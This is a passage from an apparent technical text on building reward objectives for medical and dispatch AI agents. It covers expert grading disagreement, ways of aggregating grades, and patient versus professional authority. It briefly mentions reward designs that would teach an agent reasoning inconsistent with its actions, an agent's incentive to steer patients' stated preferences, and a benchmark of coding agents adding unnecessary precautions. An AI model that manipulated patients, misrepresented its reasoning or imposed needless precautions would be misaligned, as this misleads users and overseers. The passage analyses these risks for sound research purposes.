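Training needs a single standard, but it usually draws on several experts. Two senior dispatchers can listen to the same call and disagree about whether the agent asked enough questions, and someone then has to decide what the agent should learn from the call. The right decision depends partly on why they disagree. One dispatcher may be stricter in general, or the two may judge this call differently.

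### Where the disagreement in HealthBench comes from

HealthBench includes a set of answers that several physicians graded independently. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. In each case, physicians judged whether one answer met one of 34 general criteria. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

That is less agreement than it sounds, because 77% of the verdicts were "met". Two physicians who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4 on these figures, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. HealthBench reported lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gave the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight.

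Borgohain and Mariathas then used variance decomposition to find where the differences came from. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance measures how much the grades differ. The method estimates how much of that variance is predictable from the grader's identity alone, and how much from the criterion alone.

| Source of variation in the grades | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
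| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small because few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. It corresponds to a typical gap of about seven percentage points between one physician's pass rate and the average. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points. The criterion's share reflects that some criteria are harder to meet than others, but that doesn't make them harder to agree on. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting the most contested criteria would probably help only a little.

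Borgohain and Mariathas interpret these shares using terms from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, such as one dispatcher marking every call lower than her colleagues. Pattern noise is a difference that depends on the case, as when one dispatcher is strict about elderly patients and another about short calls. Occasion noise is the difference between a judge's verdicts on the same case at different times.

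Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise by treating all of the 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise. Their model has no term for the answer, so that figure also includes real differences between good and bad answers. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. If two graders disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. About 60% of the variation therefore comes from physicians giving different verdicts on the same case, and a little over 20% from real differences in how well the answers met the criterion. Noise is still the largest part, and very little of it is level noise.

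Each kind of noise affects GRPO differently. If a strict dispatcher grades all eight attempts at a call and lowers every score by the same amount, the group's average falls equally and every advantage stays the same. If a strict dispatcher grades half the attempts and a lenient one grades the rest, some attempts score higher only because of who graded them. Pattern noise remains even with a single grader, so an agent trained on the grades of a dispatcher who dislikes short calls will learn to prolong calls. Occasion noise should average out over many attempts.

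Experts rarely have time to grade every attempt in a training run, so their disagreement mostly affects the agent through the criteria, reference answers and graded examples that a model grader uses.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Some HealthBench conversations are tagged with the kind of uncertainty present, as agreed by physicians in a separate process. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across these tags. The last column shows the odds of disagreement relative to the odds when there was no uncertainty.

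| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This may be because physicians agree that when medicine has no settled view, the answer should say so and set out the options. But when a user leaves out the patient's age, one physician may picture a child and another an adult.

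This result is a reason to give dispatchers the recording and a list of free crews before they grade a call. It is unclear how much this would help, because the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The tags were also not assigned at random, so conversations with missing information may be harder to grade for other reasons. A better test would add the missing facts to half of these conversations and have new physicians grade them all.

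The data have other limits. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements were ties. No physician graded the same case twice, so the analysis can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Occasion noise could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Every HealthBench case concerns a single answer, so the analysis also can't show how experts would judge a series of decisions.

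### Some qualities are easier to agree on

Agreement also depends on which quality the experts are rating. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy in India. Three medical experts rated 59 of its answers on scales from 1 to 3, but only 18 answers got ratings from all three. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences between ratings more than small ones.

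| Quality | Weighted kappa between experts | Ratings within half a point of the other experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.45 | 78% |
| Fit with the local language and culture | 0.37 | 75% |
| Communication | 0.14 | 72% |

The two columns seem to contradict each other for communication because the experts gave similar scores but didn't agree on which answers were better or worse. For GRPO, that disagreement matters more than the similarity of the scores, because the algorithm learns from which attempts score above the group's average. A reward built on these communication ratings would reflect little more than the rater's taste.

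By contrast, in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters of whole hearing consultations agreed more closely on which ones were better than on how many points each deserved. The disagreement was mostly about how high or low each rater scored overall, which GRPO can tolerate if the same person grades the whole group.

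People also agree more about what happened than about how to interpret it. *CUA-SWE* (2026) had two reviewers annotate 32 attempts by software agents. They always agreed on whether the agent had observed the relevant behaviour on screen, but agreed less often on how the agent had interpreted it. *ATBench* (2026) compared three graduate students' labels for 50 unsafe agent runs with the benchmark's final labels. On average, the students matched the final label for the type of harm in 85% of cases, but matched the label for how the agent had failed in only 67%. Graders using a rubric for emergency calls are therefore likely to agree more often on "Asks when the pain began" than on "Recognises the significance of the answer", even though the second is closer to what an expert cares about.

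### What a series of decisions adds

Experts may approve of the same outcome but disagree about the steps an agent took to reach it. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of judgement with WARD, a benchmark built from the hospital records of 40 patients. An agent manages each patient one action at a time, such as asking a question, ordering a test or starting treatment. Two senior clinicians, who did not know which model they were judging, rated 40 complete runs from 1 to 7. Their agreement was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.82. However, the runs differed greatly in quality, and nine of the weakest model's ten runs ended early because of invalid output, so it was easy to agree that those runs were poor.

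Physicians agreed much less about what to do next. Three physicians each worked through 50 decision points, seeing only what was known at the time, and Ding and colleagues compared their choices with a reference that other physicians had approved. Their F1 scores, which fall when someone omits actions in the reference or adds others, were 27, 34 and 43 out of 100. The models averaged 16. The scores were low partly because matching was strict. If the reference action is to check the blood count, kidneys, liver and symptoms before more chemotherapy, a physician who mentions only the blood count gets no credit. But the same rules applied to all three physicians, whose scores still differed by up to 16 points.

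Another problem is that a patient's record contains only the steps the real doctors took. Just over half of the actions the agents carried out in WARD were valid steps for which the record had no result. Ding and colleagues don't automatically count these as errors, but a reward based on progress through the recorded steps would discourage them.

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics that accept different ways of conducting a video consultation. The rubrics separate "non-negotiable" elements, such as recommending urgent care when the patient needs it, from "flexible" ones, such as the order of the questions. For the abdominal pain call, checking consciousness and breathing would be non-negotiable, but an agent could ask about sweating before or after the history of aneurysm.

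Grading every step separately gives experts more chances to disagree. In *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians marked individual steps of written medical reasoning as right or wrong. They agreed on 84.7% of the 5,763 steps that received a second, independent label, with a kappa of 0.69. If disagreements on different steps were independent, two physicians would agree on every step of a ten-step trajectory only 19% of the time. Real disagreements probably cluster, which would raise the figure. The reasoning chains also contained planted errors, which may be more distinct than an agent's own mistakes.

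Agreeing on which step caused a failure is harder still. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students read long records of failed agent runs and picked the step at the root of each failure. Pairs of students chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. The students were not professionals in the tasks the agents were doing, so experts might agree more often.

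Sometimes such annotators disagree because they are answering different questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the earliest step where a run went off course from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Suppose an agent moves on at turn 2 without asking when the pain began, then sets a low priority at turn 6. One dispatcher might blame turn 2, while another might blame turn 6 because the agent could still have asked just before deciding. Both can be right, but a training method that penalizes a single step can use only one of their answers.

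Knowing the outcome can also affect where people place the blame. The students in *LongRCA Bench* knew that every run had failed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) withheld the outcome from one human annotator and from Claude Opus 5.5, and mixed successful runs in with the failed ones. Both avoided flagging the successful runs. But in the failed runs, they mostly blamed a step where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or did not change. Hiding the outcome protects against hindsight, but it evidently doesn't make people good at finding the decisive mistake. The study had only one human annotator and did not check whether that person would have chosen differently after learning the outcome.

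Reported agreement can be higher than independent experts would reach. *Failure as a Process* (2026) gives kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 for labels on failed coding runs, but both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6. They may have agreed partly because neither had much reason to change it.

Experts can also disagree about when an agent should stop asking questions. A dispatcher who would have sent the ambulance after the third answer will see the next four questions as a delay, while a colleague may see them as thorough. If one gives those questions +1 and the other −1, the average is 0, the same as for a question neither of them cares about. HealthBench suggests that this kind of disagreement may be common. Of its seven themes, physicians disagreed most about the two closest to a dispatcher's work, seeking context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%).

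### When majorities contradict each other

A majority vote on each criterion can produce a standard that no expert holds. Suppose three dispatchers review the abdominal pain call and judge whether the caller described a danger sign, whether such a sign would warrant top priority, and whether the call should get top priority.

| Dispatcher | Danger sign present | Such a sign warrants top priority | Top priority for this call |
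|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each dispatcher's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both claims and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule for combining judgements can guarantee a complete and consistent result if it must handle any consistent set of views from each expert, count the experts equally and treat every claim the same way.

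Grading an agent by step now conflicts with grading it by outcome. Suppose a rubric follows the majority on all three questions, giving 2 points for recording the danger sign, 2 for stating that such a sign warrants top priority, and 3 for setting a lower priority. The table shows the scores for four attempts. Each of the first three follows one dispatcher's view throughout.

| Attempt | Danger sign | Warrants top priority | Lower priority | Score |
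|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4/7 |
| Follows B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5/7 |
| Follows C | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5/7 |
| Accepts both claims, then sets a lower priority | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7/7 |

The average score is 5.25 out of 7, so GRPO would reinforce only the last attempt, even though it contradicts itself and all three dispatchers would reject it. Changing the weights doesn't help, because that attempt gets full marks under any positive weights. The agent would learn to write reasoning that doesn't match its actions.

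Engineers can avoid the contradiction by taking the dispatchers' majority view on each of the two claims and deriving the priority from those. The agent then learns a reason it can apply to other calls, but it gives this call a priority that two of the three dispatchers reject. Engineers can instead grade only the priority. This follows the majority's decision but gives the agent no consistent reason for it, and it rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a chain of reasoning includes an invented blood test result but still reaches the correct tumour diagnosis.

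It would be better to find out why B and C object. C disagrees about what the caller said, and replaying the recording might settle that. B's objection is about how much risk justifies an advanced crew, so a recording can't settle it. If C changes his mind after listening again, the majority switches to top priority and the contradiction disappears. The agreement studies above measure each label separately, so they can't show how often such contradictions arise among real graders.

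### Ways to combine the grades

Suppose a criterion is worth 4 points, and two of three experts say the agent met it. The reward depends on how the designers handle the third expert's disagreement.

| Method | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 points |
| Average of the grades | 2.7 points |
| Discussion to consensus | 4 points or none, depending on who persuades whom |
| Dropping contested criteria | Nothing either way, because the criterion leaves the rubric |
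| Deferring to a person | A human decision on the case, or credit for handing it over |

A majority vote gives a clear signal but treats a two-to-one split like a unanimous verdict, so the agent has no reason to prefer an action that everyone accepts. Voting helps by cancelling individual mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 90% of the time. Experts who trained together are likely to share some mistakes, which makes the gain smaller. A vote can also override a distinct point of view. When three doctors scored medical agents' reasoning in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026), one ranked the attempts differently from the other two. The paper describes that doctor's style as idiosyncratic, but the scores alone can't show whether the doctor was careless or had noticed something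 the others missed.

Averaging keeps some of the disagreement in the reward, and its effect on reliability is well supported. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the things rated. If one rater's reliability is *R*₁ and raters' errors are independent, the average of *k* raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

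For the hearing consultations, one rater's grades had a reliability of 0.57 and the average of two raters' grades had a reliability of 0.73, as the formula predicts. Reaching 0.90 would take seven raters. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), averaging three experts' grades of interviews conducted by students raised reliability from 0.58–0.66 to 0.80–0.85. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share, so reliable grades aren't necessarily correct.

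An average also hides how the experts' grades differed, as with the questions that one dispatcher graded +1 and the other −1, so it can help to keep every grade. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) compares a system's diagnoses with the range of expert opinions instead of a single reference, after finding that experts often differed from one another more than AI models differed from the experts' consensus. A reward based on the same principle would accept any decision within the experts' range. The agent would not have to imitate one expert's habits, but a single careless expert could widen the range to include a bad decision. The paper tests this comparison for evaluating diagnoses, not as a training reward.

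Whichever method designers use, they should distinguish an expert who sees no difference from one who doesn't feel qualified to judge. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients for realism in 41 scenarios. One of them, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 scenarios "comparable", mostly because they were outside that specialty. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers counted only the 19 scenarios where this physician had given a definite view. A reward that treated the other 22 as ties would have pulled the scores closer together for no medical reason.

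Discussion can reveal a fact that one expert missed, so it seems best suited to disagreements like the one with dispatcher C. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which studies unnecessary precautions by coding agents, two experts label each run separately and then revisit the evidence until they agree. Only the agreed records serve as references for the grader. Before their study began, Shah and colleagues had their raters score the same consultations and reconcile their differences, which could fix a misreading of the rubric before it affected hundreds of grades.

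A label agreed through discussion can look more certain than it is, because it doesn't record who conceded. In *CUA-SWE*, adjudication of 110 differences between two reviewers changed the first reviewer's label in only 17 cases. The first reviewer may usually have been right, or the process may have favoured the existing label. None of these studies trained one agent on consensus labels and another on the original grades, so there is no direct evidence that consensus labels produce a better agent.

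Dropping contested criteria leaves a rubric that graders can apply consistently, but it gives the agent no guidance on the points that experts find difficult. If the designers dropped every criterion about when to stop asking questions, most of the remaining criteria would probably reward asking more. Dropping contested cases also makes the remaining data look more reliable. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three annotators look for the critical mistake in 110 coding runs and kept the 86 on which at least two agreed. The reported kappa of 0.67 covers only those 86. Zheng and colleagues adopted physicians' corrections only when at least two of three language models supported them, which excluded 1,600 of 14,982 candidates. This removes some physicians' errors, but it could also remove cases where the physician knew something the models didn't.

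Deferring to a person keeps contested cases out of the automatic reward if the system can recognise them. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians. Simple features such as answer length gave an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is random guessing, and a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. They cite an AUC of 0.78 for predicting disagreement about eye scans, so the task may be easier when experts grade standard images. For conversations, the safest approach may be to have at least two experts grade a sample and send their actual disagreements to a third, as Ding and colleagues did when building WARD's reference answers.

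An agent can also hand over to a dispatcher during a call, and the reward must then include a value for doing so. If a correct priority earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and handing over earns 0.6, the agent does best by handing over whenever its chance of being right is below 60%. If the value is too high, it will hand over nearly every call. The Indian pregnancy chatbot does something similar by answering apparent emergencies with messages that experts wrote in advance. In a test with 90 emergencies and 60 other questions, Jha and colleagues found that it escalated 78 of the emergencies and nine of the others. Ten of the 12 emergencies it missed called for same-day rather than immediate care. Experts are presumably more likely to disagree about these cases too, because they are less clear-cut. Handing over also takes time that a patient with a ruptured aneurysm may not have, and the decision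 may still depend on whether dispatcher A, B or C takes the call.

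## Professional norms and the priorities of patients and communities

Dispatchers A, B and C disagreed about the abdominal pain call, but even a unanimous decision could have been wrong for the patient. Suppose the eighty-year-old man knows he has an aneurysm. He has discussed it with a surgeon, refused an operation, and said he would rather die at home than in intensive care. When the pain comes, his wife panics and calls an ambulance. A rubric that rewards the agent for sending an advanced crew and alerting a surgical team would suit most patients, and every clinician might endorse it. But an agent that earned full marks on this call would be steering the man towards the surgery and intensive care he had tried to avoid.

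Measures of agreement can't reveal this problem. If clinicians all place the same high value on an extra year of life, they will grade alike, whatever their patients think it is worth.

### What an expert contributes

A criterion such as "Arranges transfer to a surgical centre" combines several kinds of judgement, and clinicians have more authority over some of them than others.

| Judgement | In this man's case | Who should settle it | Place in the objective |
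|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about consequences | His chance of surviving with and without surgery | Clinicians, from the evidence | Reference answer or factual criterion |
| Professional duty | Telling the truth, respecting a refusal, avoiding a drug he is allergic to | The profession and the law | Hard constraint |
| Trade-off between goods | Whether a chance of more years is worth the operation and recovery | The patient | A weight that differs between patients |

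Facts and duties can go into a shared rubric because they apply equally to everyone with the same findings, but a fixed weight on a trade-off will be wrong for some of those people. Zhao notes that any reward combining several health outcomes includes judgements about trade-offs, and recommends testing how changing the weights affects the policy. If a small change produces a very different policy, there is a problem with the objective, and the study's results don't justify calling any one policy the best.

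Professionals can also mistake a trade-off for a matter of clinical judgement. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a small woman with diabetes that her baby had a 9–10% chance of getting stuck at the shoulders during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician believed that women told about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby got stuck and was left with severe disabilities. Expert witnesses defended her decision not to mention the risk as accepted practice, so a rubric they wrote could have given the consultation full marks. The UK Supreme Court, however, held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant.

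### Who should have the last word

The case for professional authority is strongest when the agent can't verify what the patient wants. A frightened caller may misreport her husband's wishes, or he may have changed his mind. Sending a crew that turns out to be unwanted is usually easier to correct than failing to send one.

Professional norms such as triage rules also protect patients who ask for less than they need. Nearly every caller would prefer the most advanced crew, so an agent that simply followed preferences would favour the most insistent callers.

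Another reason is that clinicians and their employers are legally responsible for the care they give. In English law, a competent adult can refuse even life-saving treatment but can't require a doctor to provide treatment that the doctor considers clinically inappropriate. An agent could likewise let a patient reject any option but choose only among clinically acceptable ones.

One reason to give patients authority is that they live with the result. Medical training teaches doctors what a drug does to memory, but not how much a particular person minds forgetting things. A doctor who decides how much that should matter to a patient is applying a personal preference, even if colleagues share it. The problem is more serious with an agent because it can apply one set of priorities to everyone who uses it, whereas a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can at least look for another doctor.

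These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the professional's strongest points are about facts, duties and other patients, while the patient's are about their own life. The hardest cases are trade-offs between people. A dispatcher's past decisions can suggest how much worse she thinks it is to miss an emergency than to tie up an advanced crew, but her experience doesn't give her the authority to set that trade-off for a whole town.

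### Whether models act on what patients say

Giving patients authority over trade-offs achieves little if the agent mentions their preferences without changing its recommendations. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how much a patient's stated values changed the recommendations of four language models. The two test cases came from notes on American Medicaid patients. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

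Each case had 13 versions. One gave no preference, and each of the other 12 added a patient's statement from one end of one of six scales: autonomy, quality versus length of life, risk, treatment burden, cost, and natural versus conventional treatment. In one version, for example, the patient said that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models made a single recommendation for each version, 104 in all, and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5. Basu measured how much each rating differed from the rating for the version without a preference.

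| Model | Rating with no preference (heart case, cancer case) | Average movement, in points | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3, 3 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2, 2 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4, 3 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2, 2 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

The last column covers only the eight statements that implied more or less aggressive treatment. In every usable response, the models reported that they had acknowledged the patient's values. This is weak evidence, because the prompt told them to use stated preferences and they filled in the true-or-false acknowledgement field themselves.

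The average movements are 13% to 27% of the four points available. The paper also gives a range of 3% to 7%, apparently from dividing by four twice. Neither range shows that the models moved too little, since nobody established how far they should have moved. For example, chest discomfort may need the same tests whether or not the patient worries about cost. A model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point, and keeping the same score counts as a failure even if its cautious plan already suits a patient who wants fewer side effects.

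The differences between models are more troubling. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its plan for the heart patient two points higher than Claude or Gemini rated theirs, a bigger gap than the average effect of anything the patient said. No clinician checked the ratings, so part of the gap may come from the models using the scale differently. But if the plans differ as much as the ratings, the choice of model could affect a patient's treatment more than the patient's wishes do.

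Basu then tried six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case. Having the model list the patient's values before deciding slightly reduced the average movement. Having it score each option against several criteria increased the movement from 0.67 to 0.92 points. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect, which is unsurprising with one case and one response per version.

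"Acknowledges the patient's preferences" is a poor rubric criterion because, if every attempt meets it, it provides no training signal for GRPO. A better test would follow Basu's design and run the same case twice with opposite preferences. The grader could then check that the plan changes appropriately while the facts and safety advice stay the same. Someone would still have to define an appropriate change, or the agent could earn credit for changing its plan at random.

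The study gave the models each preference in a sentence. An agent that conducts a whole consultation has to ask about the patient's preferences, notice when an answer is ambiguous, and still apply the answer when it orders a test ten turns later. It could fail at any of these steps.

### Putting a preference into the reward

A reward can include the patient's preference directly. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, use the formula

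$$U = \Phi(H)\,F + (1-\Phi(H))\,S$$

*F* measures the treatment's efficacy and *S* its safety. The paper calls *S* "toxicity", but the formula adds it, so a higher *S* has to mean fewer side effects. *H* is the patient's current preference, estimated from a questionnaire. The cumulative normal distribution function, Φ, converts *H* into a weight between 0 and 1. An *H* of 0 gives efficacy and safety equal weight, and a higher *H* gives more weight to efficacy.

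Zhong and Wang give the example of epilepsy drugs, which can prevent seizures but cause drowsiness and poor concentration. Suppose two patients, Anna and Ben, have identical seizures and test results. Drug A scores 0.9 for efficacy and 0.4 for safety, and drug B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Anna needs to drive to work, which she can't do unless her seizures are under control. Ben is a student in a city with good public transport and cares most about a clear head.

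| Patient | *H* | Weight on efficacy | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.84 | 0.8 | **0.80** | 0.64 |
| Ben | −0.52 | 0.3 | 0.55 | **0.74** |

Anna should take drug A, and Ben should take drug B. A rubric that lists only one drug as correct for these findings would be wrong for one of them, even if every neurologist had approved it.

The formula still depends on professional judgement, because someone has to choose the scales for *F* and *S*. For a patient with an *H* of 0, drug B scores higher than drug A, by 0.70 to 0.65. If the designers halved every safety score, drug A would score higher, by 0.55 to 0.50, although the patient's answers had not changed. A questionnaire can show that Anna cares more about seizures than Ben does, but only a direct question would show how many hours of drowsiness each of them equates with one seizure.

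The published method can also fail to distinguish between Anna and Ben. It uses their preferences to calculate the reward, but then fits a decision tree that assigns treatments by patient characteristics. If Anna and Ben have the same recorded characteristics, the tree gives them the same drug. The one-stage simulations couldn't reveal this weakness because the correct treatment depended only on those characteristics. In these simulations, which involved no real patients, the method chose the correct one of two treatments for 87% of patients with a sample of 300, compared with 71% for an earlier method. With a sample of 1,000, the figures were about 97% and 77%.

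### When preferences change

Ben might move to a suburb after university and need to drive. Zhong and Wang re-estimate *H* at each stage of treatment and add up the utilities, so Ben's plan can switch to drug A when his weight on efficacy rises to 0.8. An agent that treated his first recorded preference as permanent would keep him on the wrong drug.

Changing preferences are harder to handle when the treatment is irreversible. Suppose A and B were operations with the same scores, and Ben will live with the result for one year in the city and ten years after the move. If he is certain to want what Anna wants after he moves, A is worth 0.55 + 10 × 0.80 = 8.55 and B is worth 0.74 + 10 × 0.64 = 7.14. A has the higher expected total if the probability that his preferences will change this way exceeds about 60%. The agent would then rely on a forecast to recommend the operation Ben doesn't want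 today. Patients' authority over their own trade-offs doesn't settle whether their current or future preferences should count. The agent should at least tell Ben about the forecast, so he can decide how much weight to give it.

The formula also gives an agent a reason to change the patient's mind. If Ben is taking drug A, persuading him to care more about seizures raises his utility from 0.55 to 0.80 without changing his health. Zhong and Wang's program learns from records and never talks to patients, but a language-model agent does. Basu quotes a warning by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that such models might subtly steer patients towards particular values. One precaution is to have someone other than the agent record the patient's preference before the conversation, then score the conversation against that record. But patients sometimes change their minds for good reasons while discussing their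 options, and the agent would get no credit for responding to the change.

### Asking people what a transplant system should achieve

Decisions about donor hearts affect many patients, so no single patient's preference can settle them. The weights in the US system that now allocates lungs, and may soon allocate hearts, came partly from asking people which patient attributes, such as blood type or distance from the donor, should matter more. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that such questions confuse means with ends. A person may know that fewer patients should die waiting without knowing how many points a blood type should be worth.

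Participants compared the results of whole allocation policies on six measures. In one example, option B gave 0.7 more years of life per donated heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but 55 fewer transplants a year for people from disadvantaged areas. Participants could choose A or B, or say it was too close to call.

The method assumes that a person's overall judgement is a weighted sum of the six measures, with weights that add up to 1. Each answer rules out some weights. For example, if B scores 0.2 higher on years of life and 0.1 lower on transplants for disadvantaged people, with everything else equal, anyone who prefers B can't give the second measure more than twice the weight of the first. The program starts with questions that divide the remaining possible weights roughly in half, then switches to a slower procedure that guarantees a close estimate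 if the answers are consistent.

Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey, answering about 40 questions each on average. Their average weights were:

| Measure | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donated heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients receiving a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
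| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

To test the weights, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each person ten more questions. The weighted sum predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call". They also gave language models the earlier answers of the 13 people who had written explanations, along with the explanations. The best language-model method predicted 79.2% of these people's new answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. The difference is four answers out of 130, so it shows only that giving the language models the explanations didn't help them beat a simple formula.

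A weighted sum can't represent every moral view. For example, no set of weights can express the view that the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients must never fall below 50%. Zilberstein and colleagues defend using a weighted sum by proving that, without a restriction like this, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of measures. That is a good practical reason, but some of the wrong predictions may come from people who believe certain limits must never be crossed.

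The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average participant's utility and tested it on records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect knowledge of future donors and patients, compared with 66% for the existing US policy. But a simpler policy that gave each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the finer details of people's preferences. Those details mattered more for disadvantaged patients, whose transplant rate was 66.2% under the trained policy and 60.8% under the simpler one.

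The participants limit the study more than the mathematics does. The 26 academics don't represent transplant centres, patients or donors' families, although the paper compares their number to the number of large US transplant centres. The results also leave out people who gave up, after about eight questions on average. The study is therefore better evidence for the method of asking than for these particular weights.

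### Combining the goals of different groups

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged their participants' weights, which is equivalent to maximising the participants' total utility. The large standard deviation in the weight for hard-to-match patients suggests that a few participants cared about them a great deal. Averaging dilutes that concern. It can also reward exaggeration, because someone who values two measures equally but expects others to neglect one can move the average by claiming to care only about that one.

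*Balancing Act*, by Verma and colleagues, describes the Social Choice Language Model, in which the user picks the formula that selects among the language model's reward functions, so the system isn't tied to averaging. Suppose three groups of mothers compete for health workers' calls, and a simulation estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far each policy meets each group's goal.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest |
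|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 80 | 10 | **60** | 10 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

Averaging the scores selects X, which does very little for group 3. Maximizing the worst-off group's score selects Z, although moving from Y to Z lowers the other two groups' scores by 10 points each and raises group 3's by only five. Multiplying the three scores, a compromise that economists call Nash welfare, selects Y. Even if the language model wrote perfect code for all three policies, the result would depend on which formula the user had picked.

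Averaging counts every gain, but it can make past neglect permanent. Zhao warns that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit it appears to get from them, which then seems to justify giving it even less. Protecting the worst-off avoids this, but the result depends on how people are grouped. Dividing group 1 by income might reveal people worse off than anyone in group 3. Estimates for small groups are also noisy, so a group may have the lowest score only by chance.

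Zhao argues that no fairness measure can resolve a dispute over allocation, because equal treatment, equal opportunity, equal benefit and equal health imply different policies. This is the best argument for leaving the choice to a public body. A health ministry or transplant authority can hear from the people affected, publish its reasons and change the rule when circumstances change. It can also be slow, or listen mainly to well-organised groups. An engineer who leaves a weight in the objective blank for that body to set still has to run the service until it decides. Zhao recommends recording, at a minimum, who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules nobody may break.

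The body could set a minimum for each group instead of setting every weight. The optimiser would then maximise the average among policies that meet these minimums, much as the Ethiopian system can protect a share of total coverage while following planners' advice. A minimum of 40 rules out policy X, and Y has the highest average of the remaining policies.

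## Simulated patients and users as the agent's counterpart

Once somebody has chosen the criteria and their weights, the agent still needs a caller to practise on. Engineers can use a recording of a real call to test the agent's next response, but not a whole call, because the recorded caller can't react to what the agent says. Suppose the dispatcher on the recording asked when the pain began, but the agent asks whether the man has ever had an aneurysm. The recording contains no answer to that question, and the wife's next sentence answers the dispatcher's question instead.

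Training also needs far more conversation than real callers could supply. If an agent attempts 1,000 cases eight times each, with ten exchanges per attempt, one pass through the cases requires 80,000 replies from the caller, and each must fit what the agent just said. Engineers therefore have a language model play the caller or patient.

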